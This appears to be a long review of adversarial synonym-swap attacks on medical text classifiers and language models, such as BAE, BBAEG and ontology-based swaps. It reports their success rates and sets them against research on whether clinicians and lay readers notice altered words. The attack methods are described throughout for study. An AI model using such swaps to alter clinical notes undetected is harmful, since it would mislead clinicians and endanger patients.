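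Their own program, BAE, uses BERT, a masked language model trained to predict hidden words. BAE hides a word and takes BERT's top 50 predictions as candidate replacements. These usually fit the grammar and context but may not preserve the meaning. If "good" is hidden in "the food was good", for example, BERT might predict "bad". BAE therefore discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word or that give the new sentence a similarity score below 0.8 with the original.

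When BAE could only replace words, its smoother replacements lowered the accuracy of BERT, the strongest classifier, less than TextFooler's did on six of seven datasets. On one set of film reviews, accuracy fell from 85% to 46% under BAE and to 32% under TextFooler. BAE was much more effective when it could also insert words, but that goes beyond a term swap.

Medical ontologies are the fourth source of swaps. An ontology is a database of concepts, their names and the relations between them. A program can look up "fever" in UMLS, which combines many ontologies, and get "pyrexia". *Indication as Prior Knowledge for Multimodal Disease Classification in Chest Radiographs* (2022) made that swap when testing a chest X-ray classifier that also reads the reason for the scan.

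An ontology is especially useful for clinical names of more than one word. BAE uses a masked language model, which fills one gap at a time, so it changed "pulmonary eosinophilia", a build-up of certain white blood cells in the lungs, to "pulmonary disease", which loses the diagnosis. It also replaced the antipsychotic drug "clozapine" in the same sentence with "hydrochloride", a kind of salt. Looking up the whole phrase "pulmonary eosinophilia" in an ontology can instead give "Loeffler syndrome". Getting there one word at a time would require an intermediate phrase such as "Loeffler eosinophilia", and one-for-one swaps could never turn "back pain" into "lumbago" because they can't change the number of words.

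Names listed under the same ontology entry can still differ in use. Ontologies may list "dementia praecox" under schizophrenia, although psychiatrists abandoned the term long ago and a modern reader would probably notice it. "Loeffler syndrome" usually refers only to a mild, short-lived form of pulmonary eosinophilia. An ontology makes a replacement more likely to be a real medical name for roughly the right thing, but doesn't guarantee that a clinician would have written it in that note.

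### BBAEG, a search built for medical text

*BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) combines these methods in a program for attacking medical classifiers. The program first tags the drug and disease names in a text. It then looks up synonyms for the diseases in MeSH, the US National Library of Medicine's list of medical subject headings, and for the drugs in the DrugBank database. Next it ranks the words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's score, as TextFooler does.

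The program then has three stages of alteration, and it uses a later stage only if the earlier ones haven't changed the label:

1. It swaps words for synonyms. Drug and disease names get replacements from the databases, and each name changes as a whole. Other words get BERT's ten best predictions for the gap, minus those that are a different part of speech or too far from the original in meaning.
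2. It adds spelling noise, either by moving two letters within a word, as in "clpazoine" for "clozapine", or by attaching extra characters to its beginning or end.
3. It writes out numbers, so that "21-year-old" becomes "twenty-one-year-old".

BBAEG accepts an altered text as close enough to the original only if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. If several versions change the label, it returns the one most similar to the original.

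Mondal tested the program on six models, using one dataset of sentences from medical case reports and one of tweets. The models classified each text by whether it mentioned an adverse drug event. Five were versions or relatives of BERT, including three trained on scientific or medical text (BioBERT, SciBERT and ClinicalBERT). The sixth was a hierarchical attention network, an older design. The table gives the results for the case reports, and its last column is the attack success rate, calculated from the two accuracies.

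| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical attention network | 0.83 | 0.31 | 11% | 63% |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.45 | 7% | 48% |
| SciBERT | 0.88 | 0.50 | 8% | 43% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.81 | 0.50 | 19% | 38% |
| BERT | 0.85 | 0.54 | 13% | 36% |
| RoBERTa | 0.86 | 0.70 | 23% | 19% |

Changing about one word in fourteen overturned nearly half of BioBERT's correct answers. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer general training, kept most of its correct answers even though BBAEG changed almost a quarter of the words. On the tweets, BioBERT's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.37, while RoBERTa was again the most robust, falling from 0.82 to 0.57.

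These drops come from moved letters as well as synonyms. When Mondal tried the alterations separately on two of the models, the synonym stage lowered accuracy by about 35 points on average and moving letters lowered it by about 38. Each method alone did nearly as much damage as the whole program, so many of the texts must have been vulnerable to both. The synonym figure also includes swaps of ordinary words as well as drug and disease names. Swaps like "lumbago" for "back pain" must account for less of the damage than the headline accuracies suggest.

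The spelling noise also complicates the comparison with general-purpose attacks. On the case reports, BBAEG brought BioBERT down to 0.45, only slightly lower than TextFooler (0.51) and BAE (0.48). Part of that small lead may come from misspelling words and writing out numbers, which the other two could not do. BBAEG's advantage in text quality is clearer, since two biomedical experts rated its output more natural than that of the other programs.

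Mondal noticed that BioBERT and SciBERT lost more accuracy than the other relatives of BERT. The suggested reason is that the datasets' vocabulary had already appeared in these models' earlier training, which made them more sensitive to small changes. This conjecture fits the results poorly. ClinicalBERT also had medical training, yet on the case reports it lost 31 points, the same as general BERT, while the hierarchical attention network lost 52. A proper test would compare two copies of one model that differed only in whether they were trained on medical text.

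### Swaps made by a fixed rule

*On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks* (Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues, 2020) uses a fixed rule that replaces disease and chemical names with UMLS terms, without checking whether a particular replacement would hurt the model. Their 2021 study uses the same rule.

The researchers tested two versions of BERT with medical training on two tasks. The first task was to mark disease or chemical names. The swaps lowered the F1 score of the version trained on both PubMed and hospital notes from 0.828 to 0.345 on diseases, but only from 0.894 to 0.741 on chemicals. In the second task, the model scored how similar two medical sentences were. The correlation between its scores and the human ones rose slightly after the swaps, from 0.832 to 0.844. The researchers had changed only one sentence of each pair, and they suggest that some of the new terms happened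 to make it more similar to the other.

In the 2021 study described earlier, Araujo and colleagues repeated the name-marking task with more models and datasets. They trained each model ten times from different random starts so that one unusual run wouldn't skew the results. BioBERT's score fell from 0.937 to 0.770 on chemicals in one set of abstracts. On disease names, it fell by about 50 points in one set but only about 20 in another, from 0.887 to 0.683, although the rule had changed a similar share of the words in both. The researchers think the kind of synonym matters. Replacement names for chemicals often contain the original, as when "morphine" becomes "morphine sulfate", whereas those for diseases tend to be longer and look quite different.

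The same study provides another check on Mondal's conjecture. In the set of abstracts where scores for disease names fell most, BioBERT lost 58% of its original score after synonym swaps, and general BERT lost 59%. Medical training made BioBERT better at the task but barely changed the share of its score lost to the swaps.

A fixed rule can be very damaging without any search, partly because it can replace more words. Araujo and colleagues replaced every name for which they found another term, whereas a search stops as soon as the label changes. Rules that replace fewer words tend to do less damage. For example, replacing 30% of the eligible terms with synonyms had little effect on the study-design classifier that Ming and colleagues tested.

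Everyday swaps between a phrase and its abbreviation can also mislead a classifier. Moradi and colleagues tested whether ClinicalBERT could tell if one sentence from a patient's record followed from another. Its accuracy was 82.4% on the original sentences. Replacing a phrase with its abbreviation, such as "shortness of breath" with "SOB", lowered it to 75.2%, and writing an abbreviation out in full lowered it to 77.6%.

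### Worst case and average case

Suppose that each note $x$ has $m$ permitted altered versions $x'$, all with the same correct label $y$ as the original, and that the classifier $F$ gets the original right. For one note, the average-case error is the share of versions that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\text{average}(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x'} \mathbf{1}[F(x') \neq y].$$

The worst-case error is 1 if any version at all fools the classifier and 0 if none does:

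$$\text{worst}(x) = \max_{x'} \mathbf{1}[F(x') \neq y].$$

Researchers then average either figure over many notes. For example, a test might use 100 notes with ten versions each. If only one version of every note misleads the classifier, the average-case error is 10% and the worst-case error is 100%. If all ten versions of ten notes mislead it and none of the others do, both figures are 10%. So when the average-case error is 10%, the worst-case error can be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

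A searched attack such as BBAEG tries to find the worst case for each text, but its greedy search can miss the combination of swaps that would mislead the classifier. A fixed rule makes only one version of each text, so its result is that rule's average effect across texts. BioBERT's attack success rate of 48% means that the search found a misleading version of about half the texts BioBERT had classified correctly. The rate is not the share of synonyms that mislead BioBERT, or the chance that a doctor who happens to write differently will get a wrong answer.

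The worst-case figure also grows with the number of versions a test allows. If each of three words can be left alone or replaced with any of 50 candidates, a text has $51^3 = 132{,}651$ versions. Two searches with different candidate lists or similarity limits can therefore give different success rates for the same model.

The average-case figure is the better guide for a hospital that wants to know how often ordinary differences in wording will cause errors. The worst-case figure matters if somebody has a reason to mislead the system and can query it many times.

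Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, report both kinds of figure for the same models. They took 200 multiple-choice medical questions and had a language model reword each one in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Other models and a clinician checked that the rewordings kept the original meaning, which left 1,761, about nine per question. Sixteen small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, answered every version.

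On average, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed a model's answer, depending on the model and the set of questions. However, for 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. On one set of questions, for example, a version of Meta's Llama changed its answer for only 7% of the rewordings, but rewording affected whether it was right on 20% of the questions.

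These rewordings weren't designed to target the models' weak points, so a search for those weak points across more versions would probably have found more failures. The second figure also counts wrong answers that became right, so it isn't an attack success rate. A low figure isn't always a good sign either, because the model with the lowest, 15%, had originally answered only 29% of those questions correctly.

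Some of the instability arose because the researchers stored the models' weights at low precision to save memory. At higher precision, the Llama model's figure fell from 20% to 12%. The effect varied, though, and two of the eight models retested became less stable on one of the two sets of questions.

Rephrasing the question and turning clinical language into everyday language were among the changes that altered the models' answers most often, while expanding or shortening abbreviations usually had less effect. The models' confidence often stayed much the same when the answer changed, so it was a poor warning.

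### Recent tests on triage and diagnosis codes

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how rewriting patient descriptions affects triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Five language models made three yes-or-no decisions from the descriptions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. A language model rewrote the descriptions by changing or removing the patient's gender, or by making the tone more emotional or more uncertain. Ten physicians judged many of the same descriptions, and none saw two versions of one case.

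A change of tone might alter what a doctor should do, so the researchers also measured accuracy on only the cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open Chinese model, while the physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8. These are averages for changes much broader than a term swap. They show that wording can reduce some models' accuracy when it doesn't reduce doctors', but not how often a search for the most damaging wording would succeed.

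The overall design of a system that finds diagnosis codes can greatly affect how well it handles rewording. *Searching Clinical Data Using Generative AI* (2025) tested a system that matches descriptions to ICD-10 codes. ChatGPT reworded each code's description as a physician might record the condition, while avoiding the original words. The best design found the right code for 79.9% of the reworded descriptions in one dataset and 88.2% in another, while other designs did so for as few as 52% and 43.9%. Avoiding every original word is a severe test, but ChatGPT was following a fixed rule, not searching for wordings that the system got wrong.

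In diagnosis coding, *ACE-ICD* (Le, Haddadan and Thieu, 2025) found that 22% of the passages experts had marked as evidence for codes in hospital records contained an acronym or abbreviation. In one discharge summary, an earlier coding model missed the code for a urinary tract infection, written as "uti", but found the code for a knee replacement, written both as "tka" and in full. Le and colleagues didn't change the acronyms one at a time to test whether they caused the errors. Still, the knee replacement suggests one reason why a single swap may fail in a long record. An attacker who changes one mention of a condition can leave another, worded differently, in place.

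## Why can a clinician miss a changed term?

A clinician can overlook a changed term by grasping what the sentence is about without registering the exact word. A clinician can also read the word and accept it as a normal name for the patient's condition. Accepting "lumbago" would usually be right because the patient does have back pain, but accepting "alcohol dependence" could be wrong if the original diagnosis was abuse.

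Most of what psychologists know about overlooked words comes from experiments on general readers, starting with a trick question about Noah's Ark.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson first documented it in 1981, and Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulated their results alongside those of later experiments. Their participants missed the wrong name 52.3% of the time when answering questions on a computer, though this figure comes from only four trick questions. The rate was 35.8% with questions in a printed booklet and 26.5% with printed statements to be judged true or false. The researchers checked that participants knew the correct facts, so ignorance doesn't explain the misses.

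Büttner considers several other explanations and finds evidence against each. One is that people never take in the wrong name, but the illusion persisted when Erickson and Mattson had participants read the questions aloud before answering. Another is that people notice the wrong name and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. If so, spotting wrong names should be no harder than ignoring them, but Reder and Kusbit (1991) found that people told to watch for wrong names were slower and less accurate than people told to ignore them. Nor is the problem just that people are slow to recall the right fact. People who had recently studied the correct facts still missed 31% of the wrong names, compared with 35% without that preparation.

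A better explanation is that readers compare a sentence with what they know only until it fits well enough. "Moses" fits because he, like Noah, is a leader from the Old Testament. People are much less likely to miss "Nixon" because it fits so badly. Ferreira and Patson (2007) call this "good enough" comprehension, meaning that people understand a sentence only as exactly and in as much detail as their task requires. For example, a nurse who reads a note to find out when a patient last ate doesn't need to know whether it mentions alcohol abuse or alcohol dependence.

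Expertise only partly helps readers notice a changed term. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields and told them to watch for errors. The students had to say, for example, in which US state the forty-niners, the prospectors of the California gold rush, were searching for oil. They missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other, but they still missed some even when the errors were in bold and underlined, so they probably hadn't just skipped the words.

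Readers also catch more errors when errors are common, according to *Memory and the Moses illusion*. Deliberately altered clinical notes are presumably rare, so a clinician has little reason to expect one. Experiments that warn people about errors probably overestimate how many a clinician would catch during routine work.

### Where a wrong word is hardest to notice

How often people miss a wrong word depends strongly on how closely it is related to the right one and whether the sentence draws attention to it. Linguists call the part of a sentence that stands out its focus. The focus is Moses in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind" and the animals in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took." These are some of the results in Büttner's table, all from tests in which people judged whether statements were true.

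| Experiment | Wrong word | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Brédart and Modolo (1988) | In focus ("It was Moses who ...") | 9.2% |
| | Out of focus | 34.1% |
| Brédart and Docquier (1989) | Underlined and in capitals | 13.5% |
| | Plain, with another word underlined and in capitals | 31.7% |
| Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) | Closely related to the right word | 29% |
| | Less closely related | 16% |

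The underlining result may partly reflect caution instead of better reading. When Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) put the key word in capitals, people caught more wrong words but also more often called correct sentences wrong.

People are also more likely to miss errors in side remarks. Baker and Wagner (1987) played people sentences containing false information, such as the claim that doctors let blood with the help of rats rather than leeches. Listeners caught 88.9% of the errors in main clauses and 81.1% of those in subordinate clauses, which usually supply background. Clinical notes often mention a patient's history in a subordinate clause. In the invented sentence "The patient, who has a history of alcohol dependence, asks for more oxycodone", the reader is likely to focus on the request for oxycodone, but a classifier may still give the history a large weight.

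Readers can also miss an error because it fits the topic. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where the authorities should bury the survivors of an accident. In one experiment, 73% to 93% noticed the problem when the accident was a bicycle crash, but only 26% to 46% did when it was a plane crash. Burial fits the usual idea of a plane crash so well that readers check the word "survivors" less carefully. By the same reasoning, a clinician may be least likely to question a wrong term that fits the typical picture of the disease.

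### Words that change between two readings

The texts in all these experiments contained something false, which a meaning-preserving swap does not introduce. A closer comparison is a 1995 experiment in which Raney and Rayner had people read texts twice and, in some texts, replaced a word with a synonym for the second reading. The readers reported noticing no replacements, though they had not been asked to look for them.

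*Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (Sturt, Sanford and colleagues, 2004) tested whether readers notice a changed word. Participants read a short text, saw a blank screen, then read the text again and tried to identify any word that had changed. In one text, the police arrested a man with a hat, and "hat" then changed to "cap" or "dog". The hat was in focus when the opening sentence was about which man got into trouble, because the hat identified him, but not when the opening was about what was going on that night.

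Readers usually noticed "dog" whether or not the word was in focus, but they missed the related word "cap" more often when it was out of focus. The researchers concluded that people register an out-of-focus word less precisely, perhaps taking "hat" only as some kind of headgear.

A later version of the test used an eye tracker and changed words only to closely related words, such as "rucksack" to "backpack" and "kitten" to "puppy". Its 32 participants caught 77.6% of the changes in focus and 65.6% of those out of focus. They also reported a change in 16% and 21% of the unchanged texts, respectively, so some of the catches were probably guesses. On the first reading, they had looked at the word for about as long whether it was in focus or not, so the difference seems to lie in how precisely they understood it.

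Eye tracking also showed that even when participants said nothing had changed, they had spent longer on the part of the sentence with the new word than on the same part of unchanged texts. This result comes from only 19 of the participants, but it suggests that a reader can react to a new word without being aware of the change.

Readers miss fewer changes in some tests. In *Change detection*, participants read pairs of sentences in which "flower", for example, could become "plant" or "rose". People who read both sentences in the same language caught nearly all the changes, whether or not the changed word was in focus. Bilinguals who read the first sentence in English and the second in French caught more changes when the word was in focus. However, a pair of sentences is easier to remember than a clinical note, which can run to hundreds of words.

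### Reading only the altered note

People in the change-detection experiments had seen the original text moments before. A clinician usually has only the altered note, so a changed term can raise suspicion only if it conflicts with something else, such as another sentence in the note, a test result, their memory of the patient or normal medical usage. A clinician might question "right knee" if the scan shows the left knee, but would have no reason to question "lumbago" in a note about a patient whose back hurts.

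It is also hard to tell from a clinician's behaviour whether they overlooked a term or accepted it. A doctor who signs a note containing "lumbago" may have missed the word, or read it and found it correct. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking the doctor afterwards which term the note had used. The difference hardly matters for the patient's care if the swap preserved the meaning, because the doctor has understood the condition correctly either way. It matters more when the term is wrong, because slower reading might help a doctor who overlooked the word but not one who read it and believed it.

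### Two doctors looking for planted errors

The medical evidence comes from errors that researchers planted to test doctors and from accidental errors in dictated notes and reports. None of these studies had clinicians read notes altered to mislead a classifier.

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEC*, assembled 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error. For most of the texts, annotators with medical backgrounds started from a medical exam question and wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the patient description. The error could be a wrong diagnosis, drug, treatment, next step or infectious organism.

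The other 488 texts were real notes from three hospital systems at the University of Washington. Four medical students introduced errors into half of them by replacing a medical term with a similar but distinct one. Each new term had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. These contradictions give an attentive reader a fair chance of noticing the error, whereas a swap such as "lumbago" contradicts nothing.

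Two doctors then checked 569 of the texts, knowing that each might contain an error. They said whether there was one and, if so, marked the sentence and wrote a correction. In the table, correctly leaving an error-free text unmarked also counts as getting the sentence right.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Right about whether there was an error | 79.6% | 71.6% |
| Right about the sentence | 65.9% | 66.8% |
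| Right about the sentence, exam-based texts | 76.7% | 64.6% |
| Right about the sentence, hospital notes | 41.8% | 71.3% |
| Drug errors found in the right sentence | 72.0% | 75.8% |

Based on calculations from the published percentages, the first doctor's scores appear to cover 255 texts and the second's 310, with an error in over 90% of them. The overall scores therefore mostly measure how many errors the doctors caught, not how often they would object to a correct note. The doctors' scores may also differ partly because they read different texts.

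In the hospital notes, the first doctor was right about whether there was an error 76% of the time but right about the sentence only 42% of the time. In about a third of the notes, the doctor correctly reported an error but marked the wrong sentence. This may be partly because of how the students planted the errors. If two sentences contradict each other, a reader can notice the conflict but blame the true sentence.

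The test measures medical knowledge as well as attention. One text describes a young man who collapsed while pitching a baseball game and gives his diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The correct diagnosis was hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. One clue is that aortic stenosis typically causes a heart murmur, but the text reports no audible murmur. Someone who doesn't know this could read the text carefully and still miss the error.

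Doctors can also disagree with the answer key. In another text, a woman with heartburn and signs of anaemia has a test for hidden blood in her stool, but the key says her doctor should refer her for an endoscopy. The first doctor objected instead to the lack of follow-up after an abnormal smear test, and the second marked the text as correct. Both may well have read the planted sentence and considered the stool test reasonable, in which case they disagreed with the key rather than overlooked the change.

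Even so, these doctors were looking for errors and missed about a quarter of the wrong drugs, or at least marked the wrong sentence. A busy clinician who isn't looking for errors would probably do worse with errors of the same kind. (Software can search for them too, and Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, tested nine language models on the same collection.)

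### Errors in reports and signed notes

Accidental errors show what clinicians miss during normal work. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020) tracked the corrections that senior radiologists at a Swiss hospital made to 78,625 reports by trainees. The trainees had already discussed the cases with a senior colleague and corrected their dictated text. The senior radiologists most often added or deleted the words "right", "left", "one" and "none", each about once every 9 to 14 reports.

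The reports are in German, where "one" and "none" are *eine* and *keine*, so a single letter separates "a bleed" from "no bleed". The researchers attribute many of these corrections to speech recognition errors that the trainees hadn't noticed. But the figures count every added or deleted word, so they include some ordinary rewriting, and they leave out any errors that the senior radiologists missed. A radiologist can also check the report against the scan, which someone who has only the text can't do.

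Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied 217 notes dictated by 144 physicians from two US health care organisations. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. To count the missed errors, the researchers made their own careful transcript of each original recording and compared every version of the note with it.

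| Version of the note | Errors | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the software | 8,161 | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| After the physician signed | 328 | 0.3 | 7.8% |

The physicians' review reduced the remaining errors by only 29%. Clinically significant errors, meaning those that could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note, fell by about half, from 41 to 21. Physicians may have seen some of the other errors and left them alone, since about three quarters of the errors in signed notes involved everyday words. But 16 signed notes still contained the question marks that a transcriptionist types in place of an inaudible word, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Those marks are much easier to notice than a synonym, so some physicians probably signed without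 reading the whole note.

The errors were hard to find even for people whose job was to look for them. Two annotators independently checked a sample of 33 note versions and found 329 errors in total, but only 171 were found by both. Most of the errors that one annotator missed were minor changes to everyday words, but about a fifth concerned clinical information.

The software's mistakes included mixing up drug names that sound alike. In one dictation, it transcribed "Rapamune", a drug that prevents rejection of a transplanted kidney, as "verapamil", which treats high blood pressure. The rest of the line, "4 mg po daily" (by mouth, once a day), looked ordinary with either name.

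Some uncorrected errors are even harder to notice. A physician dictated an order for the opioid oxycodone every four hours "PRN" (as needed) for pain. The software left out "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician who signed the note put it back. The order still looked normal, with no sign that a word was missing.

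## Do people find adversarial texts natural and unchanged in meaning?

Papers that introduce a new attack often include a small test in which people approve of the altered texts. But most larger tests with more direct questions have found that readers often think the meaning has changed or that a computer has tampered with the text. Nearly all of these tests used reviews or news articles. The few ratings by medical experts are more favourable, but they come from very small studies.

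### How the question shapes the answer

One review calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", which flipped BERT's label from negative to positive. A reader could reasonably say the two versions are similar, since only one word differs, but should say no if asked whether the change preserves the meaning.

When Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler, they had raters judge whether each of 100 altered film reviews was similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar. Counting these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0 gives an average of 0.91. Morris and colleagues asked about meaning instead, using reviews from the same collection that TextFooler had altered. They highlighted the differences and had ten people per text rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". The average was 3.37, or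 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two tests differed in more than wording. Jin and colleagues attacked a simpler model, which took slightly fewer changes to fool, and used only two raters, by Dyrmishi and colleagues' count. But Morris and colleagues specifically warn about the wording. The crowd-work site they used offers a ready-made form that runs from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar", and people tend to rate sentences that share most of their words as similar, even when the meanings differ.

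How the text is presented probably matters too. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people comparing two long documents with only a few differences don't bother with the details, so they showed raters a short fragment with one highlighted swap. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 3% of BAE's scored above "somewhat agree" for preserving the meaning.

Those ratings are the basis of their estimate, mentioned earlier, that 96% to 99% of attacks change the meaning. Let $q$ be the share of single swaps that people accept and $p(i)$ the share of attacks that change $i$ words. The share of attacks in which every swap is acceptable is then about

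$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

With $q = 0.24$, the formula gives 24% for texts with one swap, 6% for two and about 1% for three. It treats the swaps as independent, which isn't quite true, and sets a stricter standard than validity. Even so, it shows why an attack that needs only one or two swaps is much more likely to produce a sound text than one that needs ten.

### Stricter limits, fewer successes

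Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and Alzantot and colleagues' program. They proposed that an altered text should score at least 4 out of 5 ("agree") for preserving meaning. Over three sets of reviews, TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other program averaged 2.70. An automatic grammar checker found more errors than in the originals in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the other program's. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "they does".

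The researchers also mixed altered film reviews with genuine ones and asked people which were "computer-altered". People picked 57% of the reviews TextFooler had altered and 18.6% of the genuine ones.

The researchers then used people's ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. Each new word had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the old one, each altered text had to have a similarity of at least 0.98 with the original, and the grammar checker had to find no new errors. Under these limits, the ratings rose to about 4, and the attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

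| Texts | Meaning score before | Meaning score after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Service reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of TextFooler's success therefore depended on swaps that people wouldn't accept. But some acceptable swaps still fooled the classifier. For example, BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" became "films".

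The lower rates may also underestimate how often acceptable swaps can fool BERT. Hauser and colleagues point out that such strict limits reject many swaps their raters had accepted.

### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 378 people, nine attacks and over 3,000 texts. They told participants that a program might have replaced some of the words, then showed each person five altered reviews and five genuine ones. Participants correctly labelled 88.78% of the genuine reviews as positive or negative, but only 71.86% of the altered ones. They suspected word changes in 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the genuine ones.

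The attacks differed widely. The last column of the table gives people's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how well the altered text kept the original's meaning.

| Attack | Type of method | Correct label | Suspected | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
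| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| None (genuine reviews) | | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

People labelled texts from the four attacks just above the bottom row about as accurately as genuine reviews, with no statistically significant difference, but they still suspected about half or more of those texts. BAE's texts aroused less suspicion than those of any other attack except FGA, but people labelled them little better than by guessing. This is to be expected, because BAE chooses words mainly for how well they fit the sentence.

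The TextFooler figures help reconcile the earlier studies. Jin and colleagues found that people gave the original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time, close to the 85.9% here. The share of suspected texts (61.5%) is also close to the 57% that Morris and colleagues found. People can generally still tell whether the reviewer liked the film, but they can also tell that something is wrong with the text.

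Participants could also identify many of the altered words. When told how many words had changed, they found 52.38% of them. When not told, they found 45.28% of the altered words in the texts they already suspected. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because the programs altered up to 40% of the words in a text, and random picks would be right 40% of the time in a text with that many changes.

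The figures also apply less well to a note with one or two changed terms, because the researchers deliberately included about as many heavily altered texts as lightly altered ones. People were more suspicious of texts with more changes, but the share of correct labels did not depend on how many words had changed.

One of their results may be reversed. They report that people were less likely to suspect texts in which they saw grammatical errors (44.6%) than texts in which they saw none (73.0%). But the questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis took "yes" to mean that a text had errors, then bad grammar did make people suspicious.

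Readers' suspicion would also be a poor way to find altered texts in practice, because genuine ones are far more common. If 10 notes out of 10,000 were altered, and readers suspected altered and genuine notes at the rates in this study, they would suspect about 6 of the altered notes and more than 2,100 of the genuine ones.

### Other tests of whether the label survives

Later work has also found that people often mislabel altered reviews. *LBA* (2026) compares five attacks that use only the classifier's label, not its probabilities. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered reviews from each attack in each of two collections. They correctly labelled 62.8% to 70.4% of the short film reviews, depending on the attack, and 64.4% to 90.6% of the long ones. The best attack changed about 12% of the words in the short reviews but only 4% in the long ones, and a long review has more unaltered sentences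 to show what the reviewer thought. The volunteers didn't label the original reviews, so some of their errors may not be due to the attacks.

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a collection of adversarial texts for testing language models, used human votes to remove bad examples. Five annotators labelled each text, which stayed in the collection only if at least four chose its original label. The screening, which included this vote, removed close to 90% of the candidates on most tasks.

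People also often change a text's meaning when they swap words to fool a classifier. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people tried to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing words. When they succeeded, other people thought the text still expressed the original sentiment only 58% of the time. This is probably because the words a sentiment classifier relies on, such as "terrible" or "riveting", are often the ones readers use to judge what the reviewer thought. The human-written texts looked about as natural as those from four programs.

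### Why automatic checks accept bad swaps

Attack programs are designed to preserve meaning, but they rely on word lists and similarity scores to do it. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 word substitutions that the attack program PWWS made in news articles. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, which lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word. For example, in "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" fits. "Urge" doesn't fit, because it is a synonym for a different sense, as in recommending that somebody stay at home.

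PWWS does not account for these distinctions. Only 20.2% of its replacements were synonyms for the sense used in the article, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. The exact shares are uncertain because a program identified the sense used in each article, and such programs make mistakes.

TextFooler's source of candidate words did no better. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word in its embeddings, an average of 0.22 were WordNet synonyms for the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms for a wrong sense, and about 27 were not synonyms, opposites or forms of the same word. Some of those 27 could still be acceptable, since WordNet doesn't list every possible replacement, but a program that starts from such a list depends heavily on its later checks.

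One common check requires a minimum similarity between the embeddings of the old and new words. Chiang and Lee measured how well this similarity separates synonyms that match the original word's sense in the sentence from other kinds of replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 against opposites, because the embeddings had been adjusted to push opposites apart, but only 0.627 against synonyms for a different sense of the word. Each word has the same embedding in every sentence, so "recommend" and "urge" are equally similar wherever they appear.

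Another check compares embeddings of the old and new text. A simplified case shows why it misses so much. Suppose that a program represents a text by the average of its word embeddings, and that all the embeddings have the same length and are at right angles to each other. If an attack replaces $k$ of the $n$ words, the cosine similarity between the two versions is

$$\frac{n-k}{n},$$

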